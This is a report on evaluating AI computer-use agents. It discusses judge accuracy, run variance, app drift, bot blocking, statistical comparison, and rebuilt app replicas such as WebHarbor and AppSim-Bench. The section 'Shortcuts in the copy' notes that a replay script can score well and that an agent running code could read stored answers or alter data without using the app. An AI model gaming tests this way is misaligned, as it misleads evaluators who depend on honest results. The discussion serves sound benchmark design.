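For each agent, the sample should include runs that the judge accepted and runs that it rejected. *CUA-Universe* (2026), a test environment for desktop agents, samples this way for each application instead. People checked 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs per application, 960 in total. They confirmed 475 of the 480 accepted runs as full successes and found 25 full successes among the 480 rejected runs.

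Half of this sample had passed, which may not be true of all the runs, so the results need weighting. *CUA-Universe* weights them by the judge's actual acceptance rate and reports 97.0% agreement. For a single agent, the weighted success rate is:

success rate = share passed × share of passes confirmed + share failed × share of fails overturned

Suppose people check 30 passed and 30 failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash. They confirm 27 of the passes and overturn 2 of the fails. The estimated success rate is 0.62 × 27/30 + 0.38 × 2/30, or about 58%. This calculation doesn't use error rates from other agents, and it can't produce a rate below zero.

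The people who check should have the task's guideline and enough training to use it, given how often the non-experts in AndroidDaily missed details. They should also record one verdict before they see the judge's verdict and reasoning, and another afterward. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Many of these changes were probably corrections, because the reasoning pointed out mistakes they had missed. But only the verdicts recorded beforehand can show how often people disagree with the judge on their own.

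Checkers can also look at recordings on which several judge models disagree. Sun and colleagues found that at least one model in their pool was right in 99% of cases, so disagreement is a good sign of where mistakes are. These recordings are harder than average, so testers should keep them out of the random sample used to estimate the success rate.

Judging 60 recordings for each of AndroidDaily's 12 agents, or 720 in all, would take about 565 hours at 47 minutes each, about a sixth of the time needed to judge all 4,200. In the example above, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, not counting how much the agent's score would change if the runs were repeated. Halving that margin would take about 160 recordings per agent, still too few to separate Gemini 3 Flash from Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores are 3.4 points apart. For agents this close, people may have to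 judge nearly every run.

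## How far can scores from live apps be compared?

Even if every run is graded correctly, two agents' scores can differ because of luck, a change in the app, different accounts, runs lost to bot checks, or the tester's own rules. Several of these can shift scores by more than the 3.4 points that separate Gemini 3 Flash from Gemini 3 Pro on AndroidDaily.

### How much does one agent vary?

Models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can take a different route each time it attempts a task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5 attempt each OSWorld task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% in all ten runs, so for about 42% of the tasks the result depended on the run.

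Removing the randomness from a model's word choice doesn't make an agent's results consistent. With it removed, the average success rate rose by 3 to 4 points for two smaller models and fell by about 4 points for a third. All three still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another.

Part of the reason is that the screen also varies. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) found that screenshots of desktop computers differed in the clock, notifications and cursor even right after a reset. In one example, two runs had the same first four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite scores. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks switched between a zero and a positive score across three runs.

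An agent's average score can stay the same between runs even when its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs on 278 tasks, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. About 24 went from success to failure, and about 24 went from failure to success.

### How much do live apps change?

Wu and colleagues retested MobileBench-OL two months after building it, using the latest app versions, and found that scores changed by no more than 5%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing which agents and tasks they used. If 17% of tasks change outcome between any two runs, chance alone can move a score by about 2.5 points on all 1,080 tasks, and by about 10 points on one of the 60-task parts. A 5-point change could therefore be real drift if they reran every task, but mostly noise if they reran only one of those parts.

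Two months is also short for a benchmark that people may use for years. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues that measuring the effect of website changes directly is impractical because it would take long, repeated experiments.

Some changes are easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) replayed 246 recorded runs on live tool servers, which agents use through code instead of a screen. When a completed call no longer matched the recording, the server had nearly always returned a different result. This finding excludes 320 calls that failed for unknown reasons, about a quarter of the completed and unexplained calls combined, so outright breakage may be more common than it appears.

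A correct agent can fail if the app's result has changed and the success check still expects the old one. Of 100 live web tasks in *WebFovea*, 13 had a reference answer that was out of date or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present *CAP*, a benchmark of 420 tasks on 108 websites. To limit drift, they test each task within about a week of writing and annotating it. They also publish the annotation time of each public task and recommend reporting the test date with every score.

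Page layouts are unlikely to change much in a week, but flight prices can, so Xu and colleagues also avoid fixed dates and exact values, and accept several answers where they can. They leave out sites that block automated access or require a login, which makes the benchmark easier to repeat but excludes much of what people do in live apps. Even with these precautions, they expect the absolute scores to drift.

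### How many tasks are blocked or outdated?

*WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the 300 live-website tasks in Online-Mind2Web. About 22% of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, an older benchmark covering 15 sites, were outdated.

The share of tasks blocked depends on who is testing. *Back to Basics* removed only 20 Online-Mind2Web tasks, or 7%, because of blocking. Its browser identified itself as ordinary desktop Chrome and did not reveal that a program was controlling it. The 7% and the 38% also measure different things, since *Back to Basics* removed whole sites that regularly blocked its network, while the 38% is a share of individual tasks.

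Comparing several agents can reduce the number of usable tasks further, because a site may block one agent and admit another. Only 139 of the 300 tasks were valid for all three agents that Wang and colleagues compared. If all three agents had lost the same tasks, 38% of the total, 186 would have remained.

These benchmarks provide little evidence of how accounts affect scores. No Online-Mind2Web task requires a login, and only one WebVoyager task explicitly does. How much scores vary between accounts is still unmeasured.

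### One benchmark, many versions

Testers have to remove or rewrite outdated tasks, and they do this in different ways. The table shows six versions of WebVoyager. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) describes the Browser Use and Skyvern versions, while *Fara-7B* (2025) and *Back to Basics* each describe their own.

| Version | Tasks | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 643 | None |
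| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Removed 8 tasks and made others easier |
| *Fara-7B* | About 595 | Removed about 48 impossible tasks and gave 50 new dates |
| Browser Use | 588 | Removed 55 "impossible" tasks |
| *Back to Basics* | 536 | Removed impossible and outdated tasks and moved 64 dates forward by three years |
| *Emergence WebVoyager* | 535 | Replaced easy tasks, named the website in each task and set dates relative to the day of the test |

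Removing tasks can noticeably raise a score. Browser Use reported 89% on 588 tasks, or about 523 successes, after removing 55 tasks as "impossible". According to Akkil and colleagues, many of those 55 were merely difficult. If the agent had failed all of them, its score on the original list would have been 81%.

Browser Use also had people check the runs that its automatic judge marked as failed or unclear, but not those it marked as successful. Such a review can correct false fails but not false passes, so it can only raise the score.

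Akkil and colleagues compared 11 published WebVoyager results, which ranged from 44% to 90.5%. Only three were published with the country where the test took place, and only three with the method for counting runs stopped by CAPTCHAs. The country matters because sites can differ by region. For example, the sports site ESPN may hide ice hockey from its homepage in some regions.

### What did Emergence WebVoyager change?

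Two people examined all 643 original tasks for unclear wording. One task asked the agent to "book" a hotel although the test only required finding one, so the new version says "find". Another asked for locksmiths who are "open now", so the correct answer depended on when the test was run. The new version asks for those open at 10 a.m.

Fixed dates were also a problem in more than 75 tasks. Moving them forward by different amounts changes the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. In the new version, a program fills in dates a set number of days after the test, such as 20.

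The rules for running the tasks are also explicit. A person may help with a CAPTCHA on a website the task needs. The tester may repeat a run after a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or an outage, but not after a mistake by the agent or a bug in its software.

The annotators agreed on 95.9% of verdicts when each task had written success criteria. If they were judging the runs described below, 68.6% of which passed, their kappa would be about 0.9. Annotators in Rosset and colleagues' study reached a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.57, though on different tasks.

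Akkil and colleagues then tested Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. It completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website.

The 18-point gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure how much OpenAI's figure was inflated. The new benchmark has harder tasks, and the websites may have changed between the tests. OpenAI had also removed an unknown number of tasks. To isolate the effect of the new rules, someone would have to judge the same runs under both the old and new rules.

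### Retries and limits

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured how much two of the tester's choices can change a score on OSWorld. They rewrote the instructions to state what the success check required, and separately allowed up to five retries after a failure. The table shows average success rates.

| Model | Original | Clearer instructions | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
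| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% |

GPT-5 scores higher than Kimi 2.5 in every column. But if one lab tested Kimi with retries and another tested GPT-5 without them, Kimi would appear almost five points better.

Step limits can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues allow three times as many steps as a person needs. In *ComponentBench*, successful runs by GPT-5 mini took about three times as many actions as the median person, so this limit could have stopped many of them. GPT-5.4 mini needed only about 1.3 times as many, which would have been well within the limit.

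On AndroidDaily, the top two agents, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, might swap places if the 40-minute limit were longer. The limit often stopped Pro, which is slower. On tasks in a single app, Pro scored 63.0% and Flash 62.7%, but on tasks in several apps, which take longer, Pro scored only 41.9% and Flash 59.5%.

### Is 62.0% better than 58.6%?

On AndroidDaily's 350 tasks, these scores correspond to 217 successes for Gemini 3 Flash and 205 for Gemini 3 Pro. The standard error of the difference describes how much it would typically vary by chance:

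standard error = √(0.620 × 0.380 / 350 + 0.586 × 0.414 / 350) = 0.037, or 3.7 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.2 points, either side of the measured difference, so Flash could be anywhere from about 4 points worse to 11 points better. The test doesn't establish which agent is better, even before considering mistakes by the judge.

With this method, the difference would have to persist over about 1,600 tasks for the interval to exclude zero. Many benchmarks don't report the uncertainty in their results. *FlyAOC* (2026) names WebArena and OSWorld among the influential benchmarks that published scores without confidence intervals or significance tests.

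An error bar can also cover only one kind of uncertainty. In *CAP*, Xu and colleagues report success rates of 8.0% for the agent Manus and 6.0% for Comet, a difference of about four of the 198 tasks. The standard deviations, 2.0 and 1.5 points, measure how much the scores vary across repeated runs of the same tasks, not how much they would change with a different set of tasks.

### Why compare agents task by task?

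The formula above treats the two agents' results as unrelated. But both agents attempted the same tasks, and some tasks are easy or hard for almost any agent. A paired comparison looks only at the tasks that one agent solves and the other doesn't, because the rest don't help to rank them.

Let b be the number of tasks that only Flash solves and c the number that only Pro solves. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use to compare agents under different conditions, calculates:

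χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the agents were equally good. The scores show that b − c is 12, but not how large b and c are. The next table gives three possible pairs of values.

| Tasks that only one agent solves | Standard error of the difference | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 168 (expected if the results are unrelated) | 3.7 points | 0.9 |
| 60 | 2.2 points | 2.4 |
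| 36 | 1.7 points | 4.0 |

With 60 such tasks, the paired comparison is as precise as an unpaired one with about 980 tasks, so pairing can save many runs.

It probably wouldn't show whether Flash or Pro ranks higher, though, because their results would have to differ on no more than 36 tasks, or about 10% of the list. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini's own results differed between runs on 17.3% of tasks, and two different models will usually differ on more.

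Repeating each task reduces the randomness in scores. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses five runs per task. A tester can then compare the number of successes on each task and notice an improvement from, say, one success in five to three. But repeats can't make up for a short or unrepresentative task list.

On a live app, the paired runs should also be close together in time. If Flash orders its pizzas in the first week of a month and Pro in the second, a new checkout page could cause the whole difference in their scores. *RMSWeb* (2026) reduces this problem by testing all its models in the same time window.

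Alternating which agent goes first gives better protection. Flash goes first on one task and Pro on the next, so neither always gets the earlier prices or the changes left by the other. The agents can also swap phones and accounts halfway through the test. A restaurant may still close between two runs, but this is as likely to affect one agent as the other.

### What can a score with blocked tasks tell?

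Suppose bot checks block 38% of an agent's tasks and the agent solves 60% of the rest. If it would have failed every blocked task, its success rate on the full list would be 0.62 × 60%, or about 37%. If it would have solved them all, the rate would be 37% + 38%, or about 75%. Without further assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere in between.

Repeating the test doesn't narrow this range if the same sites block the agent each time. If only 7% of tasks were blocked, as in *Back to Basics*, the range would be 7 points wide instead of 38.

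Counting blocked runs as failures gives 37%, the share of tasks the agent completed from that network at that time. This is useful to someone who only cares whether the pizza arrives. Dropping blocked runs gives 60%, which is more useful to a developer improving how the agent reads menus and fills in forms. Neither figure measures how the agent would do if every site admitted it, because the blocked tasks may be harder than the others.

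The rule for dropping runs also must not remove the agent's own failures. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* treats a run without any tool calls as a possible infrastructure failure, and excludes such failures from the score. But GPT-5.4 loaded no web pages in at least half of its ClawBench runs, and a tester would need to know whether the agent or the software was responsible. *Back to Basics* bases each removal on the website or the task's wording, never on whether an agent solved the task.

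### Do rankings survive drift?

Sui and colleagues call their scores a snapshot but say that comparisons between models tested in the same window "remain meaningful". Wu and colleagues similarly advise comparing agents by testing them at the same time on the latest app versions. With enough runs, this is a sound way to find out which agent is better now, but it doesn't show whether that agent will still be better after the apps change.

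Some evidence suggests that agents can keep the same ranking even when the test sites change substantially. Wang and colleagues tested four agents on WebVoyager's live sites and on rebuilt versions of those sites. Every agent scored higher on the rebuilt sites, but their order did not change.

But the scores rose by different amounts, from 4.4 points for Orchard-4B to 18.8 for GPT-5.1. Orchard-4B's lead over GPT-5.1 shrank from 18.2 points to 3.8. If its lead had been 10 points to begin with, the same changes would have put GPT-5.1 ahead.

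Drift can also affect agents unequally. A new pop-up hurts an agent more if it can't find the close button, and a slower page hurts one already near the time limit more. Even cosmetic changes can shift scores. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues altered the appearance of OSWorld's screens without changing the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 2.7 points, GPT-5 lost 1.5 and Kimi 2.5 gained 0.8.

Modest drift is therefore unlikely to erase a large lead, but it may erase one of three or four points. To compare agents tested in different months, researchers can rerun an older agent alongside the new one. If the older agent's score has fallen by eight points, the apps or the test have probably become harder, though the change might not have affected the new agent's score by the same amount. Rerunning works best when the older agent uses a model whose files are public, because a company can change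 or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

Keeping the task list up to date also helps. *PersonaTrail* (2026) replays recorded runs on the live site and keeps a task if at least three of them still reach the right page. Otherwise, a model given the correct answer tries to complete the task, which can show whether the page was redesigned or the task has become impossible. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) plans regular human checks and an archived version of the benchmark after every change, so that readers can see which tasks an old score refers to.

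Akkil and colleagues go further and recommend removing an impossible task from all earlier scores too. This is possible only if every tester has published the result of each task.

### What should a report state?

The table shows what a report could contain for an imaginary test of two agents on a food delivery app.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Dates | 2 to 6 November 2026, with the agents alternating on each task and a start time for every run |
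| Versions | Exact versions of the app, Android, both models and the software that runs them |
| Region | Phones and network connection in Chicago, with the app in English |
| Accounts | Two accounts with the same saved address, empty baskets and no welcome discount, swapped halfway through |
| Tasks | 48 of 50 published tasks, with two removed before the test because the restaurants had closed |
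| Limits and retries | 60 actions and 40 minutes per run, with one retry after a network failure and none after an agent's mistake |
| Lost runs | 4 for agent A and 9 for agent B, with the task and reason for each |
| Repeats | Three runs per task, with every result and the 95% interval for the difference |
| Success check | The written criteria, the judge model and the number of verdicts that people checked |
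| Recordings | A screenshot and action for every step, with personal details removed |

Akkil and colleagues also ask testers to report how long each task took. The number of actions is easier to reproduce than the time. In *ComponentBench*, the average number of actions per successful task changed by at most 0.4 between runs, while the average time changed by up to 11 seconds.

Recordings let other researchers rejudge old runs with a better judge or a corrected success criterion. For tasks with a reference answer, *WebFovea* recommends keeping a dated screenshot of the evidence, so later testers can tell whether the reference answer was wrong from the start or the website has changed. A laboratory that cannot release its recordings for privacy reasons can still publish the verdict for each run and the reason for each lost run.

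## Can a recorded or rebuilt copy stand in for the live app?

Testers can avoid drift, bot checks and leftover orders by running agents on a copy of the app. The copy can be a set of recorded screens or a replica, which is a rebuilt version that the tester controls and can reset. Testers also don't have to pay for orders or risk having an account suspended. But a copy can replace the live app only if an agent's results on the copy predict its results on the live app.

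### Recorded screens

To make a recording, a person does the task once while software saves each screen and the action that followed. During the test, an agent sees the first screen and proposes an action. If the action matches the person's, the agent sees the next screen. Otherwise, it fails the task. The app doesn't run during the test, so the agent needs no account and every agent gets the same screens.

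This penalizes agents that take another valid route, and the effect grows with task length. An agent that never makes a mistake but matches the recorded action 90% of the time would pass only 43% of eight-step tasks.

In MobiBench, released in December 2025, Im and colleagues store several acceptable actions for each screen. The tasks come from 66 apps, and a step has 2.95 valid actions on average. They recorded only one route per task because recording every complete route would have taken too much work. For the tasks borrowed from AndroidWorld, they estimate that it would have meant visiting about 6,500 screens instead of 991. AI models then suggested alternative actions for each screen. People added missing actions, removed wrong ones and voted on the result, with three people for each step.

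An agent that picks an alternative to the recorded action gets credit for the step, but the test continues along the recorded route. Suppose the recording uses the search box and the agent opens the pizza category instead. The agent next sees the search page, and its history lists a tap on the search box that it never made.

Im and colleagues compared this method with human judgment of live runs on AndroidWorld tasks, using one agent (M3A with GPT-4.1). The table groups the tasks by the number of elements on their screens.

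| Method | Up to 25 elements | 26 to 40 | More than 40 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging live runs | 46.5% | 24.4% | 17.4% | 32.3% |
| One recorded action per step | 20.9% | 6.5% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| MobiBench | 41.9% | 21.7% | 47.9% | 34.0% |

The MobiBench paper reports 94.72% agreement with human evaluators. This figure seems to compare average success rates, since MobiBench's average is about 5.3% higher than the one from human evaluation. It doesn't show that the two methods gave the same verdict on 94.72% of the runs. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, MobiBench's success rate is almost three times as high as the rate from human evaluation, but its lower rates on the other tasks mostly offset this in the average.

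People tend to record short routes, which helps explain the high scores on crowded screens. On a live app, an agent that starts on a longer valid route has to finish it, while MobiBench puts it back on the short one. But MobiBench is stricter than a live test in one way, because a single wrong action fails the whole task even if the agent could have corrected it. Recordings also can't show how an agent deals with an unexpected pop-up or a crash.

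Accepting several actions as correct still removes a large bias. GPT-4.1 led the smaller GPT-4.1 mini by 10.0 points in MobiBench, but by only 4.3 points on a dataset with one route per task.

### How AppSim-Bench rebuilds phone apps

A replica responds to whatever the agent does, so the agent can take its own route and correct its mistakes. For AppSim-Bench (September 2026), Feng and colleagues built replicas of 17 phone apps, including WeChat, Amazon, Spotify and Uber Eats. They wrote 557 tasks, based partly on what 15 volunteers said they do on their phones.

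Human developers first specify the data and pages that the tasks need. For example, the specification for a WeChat user includes a name, a picture and a status, but not the date of last login, because no task uses it. The developers give the specification and screenshots of the real app to a coding agent, then run the app it builds and correct its faults. All ten pages of the Uber Eats replica failed their first inspection and together needed 23 rounds of corrections, although the whole replica took only 2 hours and 22 minutes to build.

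The developers also fill each app with invented content, such as restaurants, messages and contacts. Before every task, software clears the app and restores that task's data. A pizza in the replica therefore always costs the same, and the restaurant never closes unexpectedly.

A tester can check success by reading the replica's own records, which isn't possible with a real delivery company. Some tasks require a change in the app, such as a new order, some require an answer, such as a total price, and some require both. To check an answer, software converts the agent's reply to a fixed format and compares it with the correct answer. Feng and colleagues checked 3,933 of these conversions by hand and found no errors.

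Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score of the 19 agents, 50.27%, but the next three were within four tasks of it. All 19 agents failed the same 159 tasks (28.55%). Broken software probably isn't the reason, because reviewers had tested the apps by completing tasks correctly and by failing them on purpose. In one of the unsolved tasks, agents had to find the combined price of the three most expensive items in a long Amazon cart. Every total they gave was too low, probably because they stopped reading before the end of the cart.

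To test how realistic the replicas look, Feng and colleagues showed seven people matching screens from the real and rebuilt apps. The participants couldn't decide which was real in 46.3% of comparisons and were right in 81% of the rest. With sequences of screens, they were undecided in 35.7% of comparisons and right in 85% of the rest. The replicas therefore look convincing, but people can still often recognise them, especially when they see several screens in sequence. An agent might miss differences that people noticed, or have trouble with ones they ignored.

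### How WebHarbor rebuilds websites

*WebHarbor*, from November 2026, contains 3,518 tasks and replicas of 153 websites. Its team calls the method "task-driven" because the tasks determine what to build. A few hundred products can be enough for a list of shopping tasks, whereas copying Amazon's whole catalogue would be infeasible.

For the 15 sites in WebVoyager, the starting point was that benchmark's existing tasks. For the other sites, people chose each site's main functions, a model turned them into tasks, and people revised the tasks. A coding agent then explores the real site in a browser and builds a replica. It tries each task on the replica, finds the first thing that stops it, such as a missing page or a form that doesn't save, and adds what is needed. It repeats this until it can finish every task.

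The replica also needs content besides the correct answer. If a search for a cheap margherita returned only one pizza, an agent could pass without comparing prices. The team therefore tells the coding agent to include at least five near misses per task, such as a pizza that otherwise fits the request but costs too much. The coding agent must also remove answers from product names and search results if a user would normally have to open a page to find them.

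The copy may omit parts of a site that no task needs. The team also simplifies interactive maps and live price displays or replaces them with static versions.

The replicas solve the problem of sharing logins because the team controls the accounts. In 1,117 of the tasks, an agent has to use an account. The accounts belong to fictional users with addresses, saved items and past orders, and the team publishes their passwords. Any laboratory can use the same account with the same history, then restore the original database in about seven seconds.

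A typical success check compares this database before and after the run, and passes only if the requested change was made and nothing else changed. An agent asked to follow one singer would fail if it also followed another. An inverse task on a live app could miss that mistake.

Coding agents don't build reliable replicas on their own. In a pilot that replicated 26 sites, 13 replicas had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. People therefore compare every replica with the original and carry out its tasks. Each replica usually takes two or three rounds of one to two hours, or roughly 300 to 900 hours for all 153 sites, not counting the time spent guiding the coding agents. The whole project took 57 people about five months.

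### What happened to the difficult test tasks?

*WebHarbor* set aside 1,230 tasks for testing and had five models attempt them. It kept a task only if two methods of judging success, a program and an AI agent, agreed on most of the runs. It then limited each site to two tasks, which left 306.

This filter removes tasks with unclear instructions or faulty checks. But it can also remove reasonable requests that are hard to judge, so the final tasks may be clearer than everyday requests. It also makes the two methods appear to agree more than they did on the original tasks.

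Even after filtering, the pass rate depends on the grading method. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.0% or 86.7% of the tasks, depending on the harness, when graded by the programs, and more than 95% with either harness when graded by the judging agent. The team says the model exceeds 95% "under both measures", but its results support this only for the judging agent.

Changing the harness made a much larger difference for GPT-5.5 on the same websites. The programs scored the model at 26.9% with a harness that works from screenshots and 79.7% with OpenCode, a coding harness with browser tools.

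### Replicas without a server

*ScaleWoB* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design. Its replicas of phone apps are web pages that keep all their data in the browser, so a program can reset one by clearing the browser's storage and reloading the page. The benchmark has 120 tasks in 63 replicas, and a computer can typically run at least 8 to 16 copies at once. Five agents completed an average of 27.92% of the tasks, while people completed 92.08%.

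The simplicity has a price. Agents receive screenshots but no accessibility tree, and the tasks can't move between apps.

A coding agent also writes the success checks, which Liu and colleagues say can work with "perfect precision". The checks read exact data, but their rules can be incomplete. In one published example, the agent being tested has to buy an art book and send it to a new address under the name TestUser. The check finds the first order for the book and looks for that name in its address, so it would pass an agent that ordered the book twice or entered the wrong street. WebHarbor's comparison of the whole database should catch the second order.

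REAL (Garg et al., 2025) is an earlier collection of 11 website replicas. *WebHarbor* reports that REAL gives repeatable responses and saves the agent's changes, but that agents start already logged in. So REAL doesn't test whether an agent can get past a login page.

### Do scores on replicas predict live scores?

Feng and colleagues report no results for their 19 agents on the real apps. Their benchmark tests agents repeatably in the replicas, but its scores don't measure how often the agents would succeed in Uber Eats or WeChat.

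Liu and colleagues gave their five agents 20 similar tasks in 17 real apps and had people judge the results. The agents ranked in the same order as on the replicas. A random order would match only once in 120 times, but the agents differed widely in ability, so even a rough copy might rank most of them correctly. With 20 tasks, an agent that completes half of them could have a true success rate anywhere between 30% and 70%, so the comparison can't show whether replicas distinguish agents of similar ability.

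GUI-Owl-1.5 had the highest AndroidWorld score listed for the five agents, 71.6%, but came last on the replicas of popular apps and, if the order stayed the same, on the real apps too. This is some reason to prefer such replicas to AndroidWorld's simpler apps.

Four agents have published scores on both WebVoyager's live websites and WebHarbor's replicas, and they rank in the same order on both. The correlation between the live and replica scores was 0.80, where 1 would mean that they rise together in an exact straight line. With only four agents, the usual 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.7 to almost 1.

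An agent's live score is harder to predict than the agents' ranking. GPT-5.1 scored 74.7% on the replicas. The other three agents scored an average of 8.2 points lower on the live sites than on the replicas, so a tester might have predicted a live score of 66.5% for GPT-5.1, but it scored 55.9%.

Some of the gap may come from the live test, since an agent can't complete a task on a page that no longer exists.

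### A ranking that changes

Other results in the *WebHarbor* paper are less favourable to replicas, although the team doesn't discuss them in this way. The table shows four agents based on the same small model. For the replica scores, programs judged the agents' results on the 306 test tasks.

| Agent | Replicas | WebVoyager, live | Online-Mind2Web, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.7% | 52.6% | 32.0% |
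| After learning from examples | 29.1% | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| After further training on live sites | 19.7% | 74.1% | 67.0% |
| After further training on replicas | 30.0% | 81.2% | 70.4% |

Further training on live sites raised the second agent's score on live sites by 14 to 20 points but lowered its score on the replicas by more than nine points. A developer who relied on the replicas would have rejected a version that was much better at the live tasks.

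Differences between the tasks may explain this better than any fault in the copied websites. Many WebHarbor tasks involve logging in, booking something or changing an account, while the live tasks mostly involve finding information. Training on live sites could have improved searching and weakened other skills. If so, each score is accurate for its own tasks, but neither can replace the other.

Testers need replicas most for purchases, messages and private accounts, where live tests are difficult. That difficulty also means there are few live results to check the replicas against. Final-request interception could provide some if an agent attempted the same pizza order in a replica and on the real website.

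A useful comparison would also need more agents. If Feng and colleagues ran all 19 of their agents on matching tasks in the real apps and found a correlation of 0.80 between results in the copies and results in the real apps, the 95% interval would be about 0.55 to 0.92. That interval would still be wide, but it would rule out no correlation.

### Can agents learn from replicas?

The last row of the table shows that skills learned on replicas can work on live sites. *WebHarbor* trained the agent from the second row on 2,288 tasks in 123 replicas. Its success rate on WebVoyager rose from 60.2% to 81.2%, even though the training didn't include any of WebVoyager's 15 sites.

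The replica-trained agent also scored higher than the agent trained on live sites, which had the same starting point and training method. This comparison is less reliable because the other agents' live scores come from an earlier paper. The websites may have changed since then, and the testers may have excluded different runs as invalid. But on 128 information tasks that were valid for all three trained agents, the replica-trained agent still scored 15.1 points higher than its starting version.

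Nearly all of the evidence concerns looking things up. It doesn't show that practising payments in a replica makes an agent better at real payments.

A replica that works well for training may not work well for measuring the result. Training raised the agent's score on the replica tasks by only 0.9 points, from 29.1% to 30.0%, when programs judged them. The judging agent found a gain of six points on the replicas, still much smaller than the gain of more than 20 points on the two live benchmarks.

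### One site in six versions

A replica copies an app as it looked at one time. *TimeWarp* tests how much changes in design affect agents' scores, using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Each has six versions, modelled on web designs from different periods. The 231 tasks and the underlying data are the same in every version, so differences in the scores come from the design or from chance.

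The table gives success rates for two models that receive screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links. The versions are ordered roughly from early web designs to modern ones, except the sixth, which is a plain layout.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

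Gemma led in the first three versions and Qwen in the last three, so a tester with only one version could have ranked either model first. When the models received the accessibility tree instead of the labelled screenshots, Qwen led in all six versions, and its scores varied by 8.1 points instead of 18.8.

The earliest designs put search boxes at the bottom of the page and leave out tables of contents, so these changes are much larger than a typical app update. The models are also small and complete few tasks. The results still show that a redesign can reverse a ranking even when the tasks and data don't change, and testing on a single replica can't detect that.

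### Ads, delays and pages nobody built

Replicas usually leave out much of what makes live apps unpredictable. The omissions Feng and colleagues list are live feeds, personalized recommendations, slow networks, loading failures and the long histories of real users. Their replicas also have no advertisements or bot checks.

A copy may also lack pages that the tasks don't need. In AppSim-Bench, an agent that opens such a page sees a message that the page is under development, which is a useful hint that it has gone the wrong way. In the real app, the agent might keep exploring.

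Feng and colleagues examined 654 runs to see how much this helps. In 28 of them, or 4.28%, an agent saw such a message and still completed the task. They describe this as at most 4.28% of measured success, but the percentage is a share of all runs, including failures. GPT-5 made 16 of the 28 runs. If it solved a third of the tasks in these apps, as it did in the whole benchmark, those 16 would be more than a fifth of its successes. Some of them would probably have succeeded without the message, so that share is an upper limit on how much the messages helped.

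Testers can deliberately add some of the difficulties that a copy lacks, as MobileBench-OL does with its prepared interruptions. One version of the shop in *TimeWarp* has pop-up advertisements. In a copy, unlike on a live site, the tester can show every agent the same advertisement or remove it to measure its effect. The same approach works for slow pages, sold-out dishes and failed payments.

To predict live performance, testers would also have to record how often pop-ups and delays occur in the live app, then reproduce them at the same rate.

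Personalisation and bot checks are harder to recreate in a copy. A tester can make the copy show CAPTCHAs at random, but can't reproduce how the company decides which agents see them.

### Shortcuts in the copy

A replica can make the test easier to cheat because it behaves the same way each time. Unless testers vary the restaurants, prices and opening screen, a script can replay a successful run. One such script scored 71.1% on OSWorld.

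Some replicas also store the answers where an agent might be able to reach them. In ScaleWoB, the app's data and the success checks are part of the web page. The agents in the published test couldn't access either directly because they only saw screenshots and used actions such as taps and typing. An agent that could run code in the page might read the expected answer or change the data without using the app. WebHarbor stores its record of the starting database where only the system administrator can read it.

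### Keeping a replica up to date

A replica keeps working when the real app changes, but it may become a worse guide to that app. An agent that *TimeWarp* trained on the oldest version of its sites solved 23.0% of the tasks in that version and 9.7% in the fifth. When trained on the first five versions together, the agent solved between 30.4% and 31.7% of the tasks in those versions and 29.7% in the sixth, which it hadn't seen.

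Keeping several versions can make a test more informative and extend its useful life. Researchers can use the old version to compare new agents with earlier results and a new version to check whether those results still hold.

However, somebody has to build and check each new version. Reviewing all 153 of WebHarbor's sites once would take about 150 to 300 hours, not counting repairs. None of these papers measures how quickly a replica becomes outdated. Testers could decide when to rebuild a replica by running a few agents on both it and the original every few months.

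### Copying brands and content

Realistic replicas often copy the names, designs and pictures of commercial apps. WebHarbor contains about 202,000 image files, either from the original sites or similar pictures from public sources. WebHarbor acknowledges that other parties may own rights to the designs, trademarks and images, and tells anyone who reuses them to respect those rights.

Feng and colleagues say they use app names only to describe what the replicas imitate, and the companies have not endorsed the project. They limit the replicas to non-commercial research and use invented data instead of real users' records. Neither team's ethics statement mentions permission from the companies.

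Invented brands and pictures would reduce the legal uncertainty, but they could also change the test. An agent may recognise Amazon's shopping cart from its training and have more trouble with an unfamiliar one. Researchers could measure this by giving agents the same tasks in two replicas that differ only in their branding.

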